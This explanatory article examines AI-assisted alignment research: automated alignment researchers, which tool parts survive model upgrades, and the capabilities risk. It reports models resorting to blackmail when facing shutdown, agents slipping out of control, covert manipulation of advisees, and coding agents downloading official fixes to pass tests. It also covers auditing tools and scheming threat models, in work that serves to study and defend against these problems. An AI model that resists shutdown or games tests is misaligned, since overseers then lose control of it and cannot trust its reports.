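# Building alignment tools for future AI models, and the risk of speeding up capabilities

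## Using AI to help with alignment research

AI-assisted alignment research uses AI systems to help make other AI systems, usually more capable ones, do what their developers and users intend. The AI used can be anything from a program that finds relevant papers to one that plans and runs experiments by itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes gradually automating this work as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Some researchers prepare for this by building software, datasets and tests now, so that they can use each stronger model for alignment research soon after it appears. The same preparations may also help people trying to make AI more powerful.

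### Basic terms

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. In test scenarios, most of the leading models at the start of 2025 resorted to blackmail when people planned to shut them down. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced training data aimed at this behaviour, and its rate fell to roughly zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards, according to *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

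Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful, whatever the purpose. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems, such as programming tasks), changes the training process and tries again. Bowkis and colleagues use this loop to explain how capabilities research differs from alignment research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave once it has real power, and they can't safely test that by giving it real power. They have to use substitutes, such as staged scenarios or readings of the model's internal activity, and then judge how much these show. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if experts may reasonably disagree about the answer, and they think alignment research contains more fuzzy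 tasks.

Day to day, though, alignment work and capabilities work look alike. Anthropic's researchers made training data, trained a model and measured the result, and a team that wants a higher programming score does the same.

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on examples that a developer has chosen, which changes how the model behaves. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running code or searching for documents, and uses the results to choose the next step. It needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and a sequence of steps. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, through prompts,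 scaffolds or light training.

An alignment tool is software, data or a test that makes alignment research faster or better. Anthropic's automated auditing, for example, uses models to study models. An auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under study to behave badly. A separate model then grades the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but also the best measure of alignment his team has.

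### Three levels of help

The simplest level is assistance, where a person does the research and a tool speeds up parts of it, such as literature search and coding. According to the OECD, Elicit, a research assistant for academics, takes the papers a user has picked and goes through everything they cite and everything that later cited them, which many researchers otherwise do by hand. Leike reports that by January 2026, Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) wrote almost all of his team's research code, whereas a year earlier people wrote most of it by hand. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The poll was small and Anthropic sells the product, but the result suggests a real gain, and from a general-purpose product rather than one built for alignment. Arguments about which tools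 will stay useful when the next model arrives, and who should have them, are mostly about assistance and the scaffolds that agents run on.

In delegated experiments, people choose the question and how to measure success, and an agent does the rest. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), researchers gave Claude ten categories of alignment failure, such as deception and violation of privacy, with public benchmarks for each. Claude took one failure at a time, searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. Anthropic reports improvement on all ten. An agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments is called an automated alignment researcher. The evidence on what such agents can do concerns delegated experiments, and so does much of the worry about speeding up capabilities, since an agent that can lower a deception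 score by trial and error can probably raise a programming score the same way.

Handoff means letting AI systems do alignment research without people checking each step. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, give the word a wider sense: the delegation of all AI research and development to agents, including decisions about safety and release. They separate doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and they judge companies to be close to full delegation of the work itself and least advanced in delegating decisions. Review is shifting quickly. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50. (Those checks look for harmful conduct, so they don't settle how closely anyone checks the science.)

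Delegating experiments can also turn into handoff without anybody deciding that it should. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people advised by an AI agent chose the option that the agent had been covertly instructed to favour 86% of the time. A researcher who approves every step but can't judge the steps has in effect handed off the work. Disputes over whether models reason well about questions that no experiment settles mainly concern handoff, as does the fear that a misaligned model could shape its successor's training. The case for building tools early draws on both delegated experiments and handoff, because the largest promised gains come when people no longer slow the process down.

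Epoch AI, a research group, has a finer scale for the automation of AI research as a whole, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the AI does large portions of a task under close direction at AL3, and that at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Assistance corresponds roughly to the grades up to AL3, delegated experiments to AL4 and complete handoff to AL5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, put 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5. Anthropic did this grading itself, from its own records.

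### Elicit and the "minimal viable product"

Elicit came out of Ought, a machine-learning lab whose stated mission was to automate open-ended reasoning. Ought trained its models by supervising the steps of reasoning rather than the final result. To answer a research question, Elicit would find papers, read the abstracts, write a one-sentence answer from each and combine the answers, and a person could inspect every stage. When Ought fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write the one-sentence answers, the answers became more relevant but at first contained more invented claims. Ought needed several more rounds of fine-tuning on better data to reduce the invented claims.

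Ought's *Elicit*, a page about the product, gives two separate reasons why Ought thought this would make AI safer. The first is that ordinary training works badly for questions without a quick, measurable answer, such as whether a plan has harmful long-term effects, so a method that handles them would make AI more useful for careful thinking relative to other tasks. The second is that a system rewarded only for results during training has an incentive to game the way they are measured. Both reasons apply even if Elicit's users don't work on alignment. Elicit is now an independent public benefit corporation and serves academics in general.

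Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a more direct plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" from the software business, where it means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. His version was an AI system just good enough at alignment research, and just aligned enough, to help align its successors. People would need to build only this one system, rather than solve alignment once and for all. Also in 2022, a small team started to build tools specifically for alignment researchers.

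This approach is attractive because its target is modest. The system can work faster than the best human experts and try many ideas at once, so it doesn't have to be smarter than they are. It also doesn't have to act in the outside world or reveal everything it knows, as long as some of its output is useful. Leike also thought that a shortage of people held alignment research back more than a shortage of ideas, and automation would let a company turn money and computing power into research.

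OpenAI took up the idea in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, and to use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years (AXRP podcast, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Leike has since moved to Anthropic but kept the goal. *Alignment is not solved* restates it as building a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that the team trusts more than itself, which he thinks is close.

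### What the proposal assumes

Using AI to help with alignment research requires a model that is useful before it is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic, has held that any system smart enough to help with alignment would already be smart enough to be trying to kill people. Participants in the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* report that view and mostly reject it; one expected five to ten years or more of useful, non-deceptive help. Events since then show that a model can be useful while its developers remain unsure whether it is safe. Models do a great deal of research work today, and Leike, writing in January 2026, describes large improvements in alignment during 2025. But Pistillo and colleagues list a series of incidents later that year, involving all the leading companies, in which agents inside those companies slipped out of control. They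 also note that standard tests failed to tell ordinary models from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

People must also be able to recognise good alignment research when a machine produces it. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, alignment research included. Much of the argument over his proposal turns on this. One participant in the 2022 discussion put the objection in numbers. Suppose that 2<sup>200</sup> possible texts would strike a human reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and that only 2<sup>100</sup> of those would actually work. A system that picks at random among the promising texts succeeds with probability

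2<sup>100</sup> / 2<sup>200</sup> = 2<sup>−100</sup>,

which is to say never. Selecting harder for what impresses the reviewer doesn't help, since every candidate already impresses the reviewer. The missing 100 bits of selection have to come from somewhere else.

The figures are invented, and another participant pointed out that the same count would also rule out proposals by humans, who are sometimes right. The reply was that a human author can examine her own reasoning and isn't searching the space of all persuasive texts. The objection therefore applies most to systems that developers train to win reviewers' approval, and less to systems that imitate how careful researchers work.

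One sceptic also used an example from cryptography, guessing that designing AES, a widely trusted encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes such a system good. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work lies in recognising a solution. Leike's position in the thread was more guarded than the slogan. He thought it unlikely that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal, and hoped that AI assistants could help them by pointing out flaws.

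Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about today's agents. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they miss. This is tolerable in most sciences because later experiments expose the errors. In alignment, an error may be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. But he argues that several areas of alignment research now have usable measurements, and that researchers can still read and understand what a human-level system does. Both points apply more clearly to delegated experiments than to handoff.

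Timing also matters. Useful models have to arrive before models that are dangerous without further progress on alignment, and researchers need enough time with them to make a difference. One participant in 2022 asked that the useful models bring at least as much progress as the field had made up to then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* observes that AI has advanced more incrementally than some people feared, which gives researchers room to try, fail and adjust. Yudkowsky still doubts that there is enough time.

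Bowkis and colleagues model the plan as a sequence of agents. Agent N and human researchers produce the evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2. The last condition is that the plan works only if the starting agent is trustworthy and each step up in ability is small enough for the previous agent to assess the next. If an assessment wrongly clears one agent, the error carries into all the later assessments.

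### Two questions about building early

If the plan is sound, the reason to prepare before the stronger model exists is the integration delay, the time between a model's release and its effective use in a given line of work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, so a team that needs four months to adopt a new model loses much of the period in which it is the best one available. A participant in the 2022 discussion made the related point that some work has to happen in sequence, so people who start late cannot catch up by adding more machines. However, the new model may make the old scaffold pointless, or write a better one in an afternoon. Claude Code's success with Anthropic's alignment team shows that general products can deliver much of the benefit to people who wait for them.

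Preparing alignment tools may also speed up the capabilities progress it is meant to guard against. Steiner's *Take 2* (2022) accepts tool-building as a legitimate strategy but calls it dual-use, meaning that it helps both alignment and capabilities research. Every other researcher would also like better autocomplete, literature search and coding help, and advancing these tools brings them forward for everyone, even if the builder never shares the model. Steiner expected such tools to favour engineering over philosophy across society, and the skills that have improved since then fit that expectation. For example, models have become much better at reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data, a skill that isn't specific to alignment. Their success on CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, rose from about 20% in 2024 to almost full marks fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's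 *When AI builds itself*.

Leike named this problem in 2022 as a main downside of his own plan, since a system that speeds up alignment research may be close to one that speeds up AI progress more. He argued that if the abilities of the underlying models are the main limit on automating AI research, that automation will arrive on the same schedule whether or not anybody builds an automated alignment researcher. This defence is weaker if scaffolds, data and know-how also affect the schedule, especially for the tools that work best.

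## Which parts of a tool carry over to the next model

A research tool that runs on a language model has several parts, and a new model affects each of them differently. Besides the model, the tool has prompts (the model's written instructions), a scaffold, data that the tool searches or that developers train on, and tests and scorers that grade the results. An agent that runs code also needs a sandbox, an environment from which it can't reach other systems. People need an interface and time to learn to use it well. Early preparation is worthwhile only if enough of this still works when the next model arrives.

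### An audit in Petri

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has most of these parts. Each audit uses an auditor model, a judge model and a target, which is the model under study.

A researcher begins with a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what to test. Given a seed instruction about the dark-web shopping assistant, for instance, the auditor writes the instructions that the target will see, plays the customers, and invents a result whenever the target uses a tool such as a stock search, so the researcher doesn't have to build a working shop. Over many turns, the auditor responds to the target and steers the conversation towards the behaviour being tested. The judge then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

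Without such a tool, researchers have to set up the environment, write the test cases and build the scoring themselves, so they may test only a handful of behaviours. Anthropic used the tool to run 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and found cases of deception, subversion of oversight and help with misuse. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

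The user can replace any of the three models. The tool is meant to be used with new targets. A better auditor can make more convincing scenes from the same seed instructions. A new judge, however, makes old and new scores hard to compare. If the old judge gave last year's model 2 out of 10 for deception and the new judge gives this year's model 3, the difference may come from the models or the judges. The user can find out by having the new judge grade the old transcripts, if someone kept them.

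### What lasts, part by part

| Part | Does it survive a change of model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No | The upgrade replaces it. |
| Prompts | Often not | They correct the habits of one model, and the next model has other habits. |
| Scaffold | In part | Memory and access to tools stay useful. Workarounds for one model's weaknesses don't. |
| Data | Yes | Any model can read the same text, though the text goes out of date. |
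| Tests and scorers | Yes, for a time | Any model can take the same test, until models get full marks or have seen the answers. A scorer that is itself a model changes too. |
| Sandbox | Yes, with repairs | It doesn't depend on the model, but a stronger model may find new ways round it. |
| Interface | In part | Researchers' needs change slowly, but a window for short questions is a poor fit for an agent that works for hours. |
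| Trained users | Mostly | Choosing good questions and checking answers are lasting skills. Tricks for one model aren't. |

Some experimental evidence suggests that a scaffold's structure carries over to new models better than the wording of its prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an ablation (an experiment that isolates or removes one part at a time and measures the effect) by Lin and colleagues. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3, and middleware, the software between the model and its tools, by 2.2. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every task, lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own. The complete scaffold also worked with models from four different families. *Harness Engineering* treats this evidence as only suggestive, which seems right for a single ablation.

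Sandboxes and tests depend on each other. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real bugs from public software projects. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. The same bugs measured programming ability only once the sandbox was strict enough. Anyone preparing a test for a future model should therefore expect to rework its sandbox.

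### The 2022 survey and dataset

In March 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme where groups work on safety projects, announced *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. The team planned a suite of tools based on language models. It expected a much more powerful model to follow and wanted alignment researchers to be the main users of such tools for the first six months after that model's release. It therefore wanted the interfaces, the data pipeline (software that collects and prepares text) and the engineers in place beforehand. Starting early would also let the team learn what was useful while the models were still weak.

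The survey drew 22 responses. Theory researchers spent their time mostly on reading, writing and discussion, while those who ran experiments spent it mostly on coding and debugging. Respondents complained about too many papers to read, slow writing, bugs and trouble choosing a good problem. Many strongly agreed that feedback on drafts from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher would make them more productive. They were less interested in a copy of the discussion site Alignment Forum with posts written by GPT. The team had asked them to assume that every tool worked, so their answers reflect what they wanted rather than what GPT-3 could deliver.

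General products now offer much of what they wanted, including help with code, summaries of papers and chatbots that answer questions about a document. The team could already see this happening in 2022 with GitHub Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool. An interface from that year would also need rebuilding, because GPT-3 mostly continued text and researchers now give whole tasks to agents.

The dataset has stayed in use longer. The team gathered the field's papers and posts into one collection. OpenAI, Anthropic and StampyAI (a project that answers questions about AI safety) have all used it, according to Coordinal Research, whose founders include Jacques Thibodeau from the 2022 team. That is a founder's account of his own work, and it doesn't show how much the dataset helped. But a collection of text is easy to reuse because the next user doesn't need the same model or software.

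### Coordinal's workflow and scaffold

Coordinal, a non-profit organisation, sought funding in 2025 for two tools. The first, a planning workflow called Seed, helps a researcher refine a rough idea, connects it to open questions in the field, and produces a detailed specification and some initial code for an AI agent to build on. The second, an automated scaffold, takes any research plan, does the background reading, writes the software, evaluates the experimental results and writes a report. A research question of reasonable size cost about $100, not counting the specialised processors that train models. For comparison, Coordinal cited OpenAI's estimate of $400 for one 12-hour attempt by an agent to reproduce a machine-learning paper.

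The first risk Coordinal listed for the project was that the models of the time might not manage fully automated research. It therefore planned to design the system to improve with the underlying model, and in the meantime to automate single steps such as literature review. It also expected some researchers to be sceptical after their own experience with language models, and planned to win over a small group before offering the tools more widely to vetted alignment researchers.

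New models are more likely to replace Coordinal's automated scaffold than Seed's specification. The specification records what a researcher wants to find out and how, and any later agent can use it. The scaffold competes with the model companies, and a year later, in Anthropic's trial on alignment failures, Claude followed much the same steps. If a general-purpose agent can follow those steps without special software, the lasting value of a scaffold like Coordinal's lies in its connections to particular data, tests and computers.

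### What the model adds and what the scaffold adds

When a tool improves after an upgrade, testers can easily credit the wrong part. They can avoid this by changing only the model, then only the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, allows both comparisons.

The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and reach the goal in few actions. The score compares how many actions the model took with how many human players needed. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward.

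When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness by September. If ARC Prize didn't change the harness in those six months, the whole increase comes from better models.

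ARC Prize also ran Astra with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses two features that OpenAI offers its customers. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Astra's best score rose to 99.9%, and the run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 before.

The other runs show how strongly the harness and the model's settings interact. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did in its best run with the Standard harness. So it makes little sense to credit some percentage of the 99.9% to the model and the rest to the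 harness.

OpenAI had tried the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why they mattered. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions unlike its training.

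| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two features added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The games differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the scaffolding clearly remained useful with a much stronger model.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes between kinds of scaffold in a way that is also useful for research tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Other companies have also had large gains from harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number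 came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

The comparison is good evidence that an agent on a long project needs to remember its earlier work. But OpenAI sells that memory as a standard feature, so an alignment team mostly has to switch it on. The comparison isn't evidence for scaffolds that prescribe the steps of research, because the Provider Adapter contains no advice about how to play. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. The fuzzy parts of alignment research can't be scored by counting moves. The results do matter for one kind of alignment tool, tests that estimate what a model could do, because anyone who had run Astra only with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it.

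### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Programming tests provide broader evidence, since many teams have run several models in several scaffolds. Most use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, where an answer counts as correct if the repaired program passes its tests. One of the simplest scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold with added tools, went from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4. Both gained about 24 points from newer models. The choice of scaffold mattered more for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whose published scores range from 23.2% to 38.8%. The survey concludes that a scaffold's complexity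 doesn't predict how well it works.

A weakness of published comparisons like these is that an agent doesn't do exactly the same thing twice, so a score can change by several points even when the setup hasn't. To account for this, Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and then repeated many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest problems, the average differences between scaffolds were 1.5 points or less, too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of the problems, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

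Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. The DeepSeek results are more relevant to preparing tools in advance, because one model directly replaces the other. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode solved 19 of the 45 problems, the fewest of the three scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 in each of its two runs, the most of the three. A team that had chosen its scaffold using the old model would probably have chosen the wrong one for the new model, although OpenCode had only one run with the old model, so the earlier ranking could be luck. The difference in cost between scaffolds also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as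 much with another.

*ReCreate* (2026) argues that scaffolds matter more than this. It compares five scaffolds around the same model. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed but another solved as room for improvement through better scaffolding. That estimate is probably too high, since five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt. Chance seems less likely to explain why so few problems were solved by all five.

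In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one scaffold and switched its components on and off while using three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model family and one model from another company. One component made the model keep a written plan. This raised the success rate of weaker models because it kept them going long enough to attempt a repair. Stronger models succeeded about as often without it, and for them the plan mainly saved money by cutting out repeated checks after the repair was done. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that struggled with the command line, while capable models could do without them at lower cost.

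Fan and colleagues got different results for context management, which decides what stays in the limited text a model can read at once. It helped most when the limit was tight, mainly because it kept the text from overflowing and ending the run. They also tried an elaborate version that stored deleted material and let the model retrieve it, but the models rarely did so, and accuracy didn't improve. The study compared models of different sizes rather than different generations, so it is only indirect evidence of what carries over to later models. Still, it suggests a rough rule that software that makes up for a lack of skill loses value as models improve, while software that deals with a physical limit, such as the amount of readable text, keeps its value until that limit changes.

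*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 72 runs where strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The scaffolds helped most when the weaker model was making errors that the scaffolds could correct. With better models, there was less to correct and a greater risk of spoiling answers that were already right.

### Will new models and commercial products make the work pointless?

One objection to building early is that new models will make scaffolds obsolete. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how good general ideas start with independent researchers, move into the model companies' own scaffolds and end up in the models. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, began as software around GPT-3, and models now do it by themselves. New models may also write scaffolds better than people do. The best scaffold that a model wrote in *AI4AI at Test-Time* raised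 a weaker model's score from 0.49 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of a scaffold based on human ideas. The models typically needed only five trial evaluations to get there.

A model can't always learn to perform as well without a scaffold as with one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a "student" model could learn to match, unaided, a "teacher" that had a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher fell short. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

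For scaffolds that carry out a search, the paper also offers a mathematical explanation, which assumes that NL ⊄ TC<sup>0</sup>. NL is a class of problems that includes checking whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, which are roughly those a language model can solve with little written reasoning. Most theorists believe the assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, such a model cannot do some searches however well it is trained, while a scaffold can carry them out one step at a time. But a model that writes longer reasoning can do more of the steps itself, so this result gives scaffolds a lasting advantage only over models that answer quickly.

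Even if a scaffold doesn't carry over to the next model, it can still help in the meantime. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that specialised agents kept an advantage over a general agent with the same model, information and tools, although a better model often made more difference than a better agent. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that some early work might quickly become irrelevant, as happened in automatic translation when deep learning replaced earlier generations of tools. They think a brief speed-up can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time. They advise builders to aim at the near future, which is easier to predict, or to prefer general work, such as collecting high-quality datasets, over scaffolding for a specific model.

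The history of the 2022 dataset fits this advice, but data has weaknesses too. A collection of alignment papers from 2022 lacks the last four years of research. Examples written by an old model can pass its faults to the next one, and examples written by people who don't understand the subject will be poor whichever model uses them. The advice works best for data that records careful human judgement, such as which of two proofs is flawed and why, or which transcripts really show deception.

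A second worry is that commercial products will overtake alignment tools, even if the models themselves don't make the tools unnecessary. Companies can put many more engineers on the problem. Popular coding scaffolds release more than two new versions a day, according to a count by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. A small non-profit can't match that pace and may do better to use commercial products, as Anthropic's alignment team does. But many of the new versions seem to achieve little. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant gain in score across 35 consecutive versions of one product when the model stayed the same, while the amount of text the product processed nearly doubled.

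Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt set out the economic side of this worry. The market fills the best opportunities first, so a non-profit's tool may displace one that a company would have built, and later automation may make the same tool trivial to copy. They reply that the market can take a year or two to catch up, and a lot can happen in that time at the current pace of AI progress. Builders can also choose work that has little commercial reward or that depends on human input. Petri's 111 seed instructions, which test a model for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar behaviour, have little commercial reward. Software customers have little reason to pay for such tests, whereas many want better code completion.

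### Builders who don't do the research

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different objection, which would apply even if models stopped changing. He thinks tools could speed up alignment research considerably, but that most of the people who want to build them don't know what to build. He compares them to founders who make products for biology labs without ever having worked in one. He guesses that this inexperience cuts the founders' chance of making something really useful by a factor of about ten if they interview and observe many biologists, and by a factor of a hundred or a thousand if they don't.

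Wentworth argues that the problem is worse in alignment because the difficult part of the work is hard to see from outside. For example, software could make experiments easier to code, but coding one takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. An automatic theorem prover has a similar flaw, because most of his effort goes into finding the right mathematical definition of an idea. The prover can show that a definition doesn't give the result he wants, but not how close he is. Someone might train a model on examples of good definitions, but a person without experience would choose bad examples. Wentworth also suspects that many people turn to tool-building to avoid the hard problems. He advises them to do alignment research until they have made some progress, then build tools for one or a few people and see whether those people become much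 more productive.

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. If coding takes up a share *p* of a researcher's time, and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

One respondent to the 2022 survey, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), estimated that coding and debugging made up 70–75% of that work. With *p* = 0.75, a tool that makes coding ten times faster makes the research about 3.1 times as fast. For someone in Wentworth's position who spends 30 working days choosing an experiment and two days coding it, *p* is about 0.06, and the same tool speeds up the research by only 6%. This difference helps explain why alignment managers at Anthropic, whose teams run many experiments, value coding tools so highly while Wentworth expects little from them. It also means coding tools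 shift the field towards experiments, whether or not experiments are what the field most needs.

Wentworth thinks tools that leave the key thinking to a person might double the speed of research on the hard problems, or at best make it five to ten times faster. He would start with software that displays what strong researchers track in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through a piece of mathematics. Most of this software would be interface, so it could keep working through many changes of model.

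Thibodeau largely agreed with the criticism. He had already taken six months away from tools to build expertise at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety research, and he planned to keep doing research while building tools for the obstacles he met himself. Another commenter argued that the factor of ten is too pessimistic, because many useful research products, such as Google Scholar and general coding assistants, come from people who can't be experts in every field they serve. The commenter estimated the loss at 30–80%, but conceded that hardly any single product has tripled the speed of anyone's research. An inexperienced founder could look for an experienced partner, but Wentworth points out that the field has very few to spare.

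TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, is a success that fits Wentworth's advice. Neel Nanda built it because existing tools frustrated him in his own research, and it has become a standard tool in the field. A survey that ran until 1 September 2026 was meant to give outsiders some of the same insight into what researchers need. Its organiser asked safety researchers which open-source tools or features they wished for, including for experiments they couldn't run because the tools didn't exist, and planned to publish a list of projects for newcomers to build. The organiser accepted that newcomers might build a good idea badly, but expected many of the requests to be additions to existing libraries, where experienced maintainers check the code. Wentworth's factor of ten already assumes that builders study their users, so a list of requests answers only part of his objection.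 The maintainers' checks may answer more of it, because they put someone who knows the research in charge of the result.

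## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

Wentworth's worry about inexperienced builders doesn't apply to the best-documented automated alignment researchers, because people who do alignment research built them. Anthropic's alignment team and its research fellows published two experiments, in April and August 2026. In both, agents beat human researchers on problems that a computer can score, although the comparisons were somewhat unfair to the humans. Two other groups also gave agents more open-ended tasks, with mixed or poor results.

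### Training a strong model from weak labels

People may one day have to train AI systems that are smarter than they are. To practise for this, researchers use a small model, the teacher, as a stand-in for people. The teacher labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision. They want the student to become much better than its teacher.

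Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is what the student scores after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. If the student only matches its teacher, the PGR is 0.

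The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In the example above, the student would get 64.6% of its answers right.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. A remote server scored their submissions. After 800 cumulative hours over five days, they reached a PGR of 0.97, or 79.4% in the example. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

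One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. It reached 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for signs of which answers the student already represented as true, and gave more weight to the examples where those answers matched the teacher's labels.

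The two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also make unlimited submissions, each scored on the same test questions. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit those questions. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Tests on other tasks are better evidence of how well the methods work.

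Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method in those tests scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code score was about double what people had achieved. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

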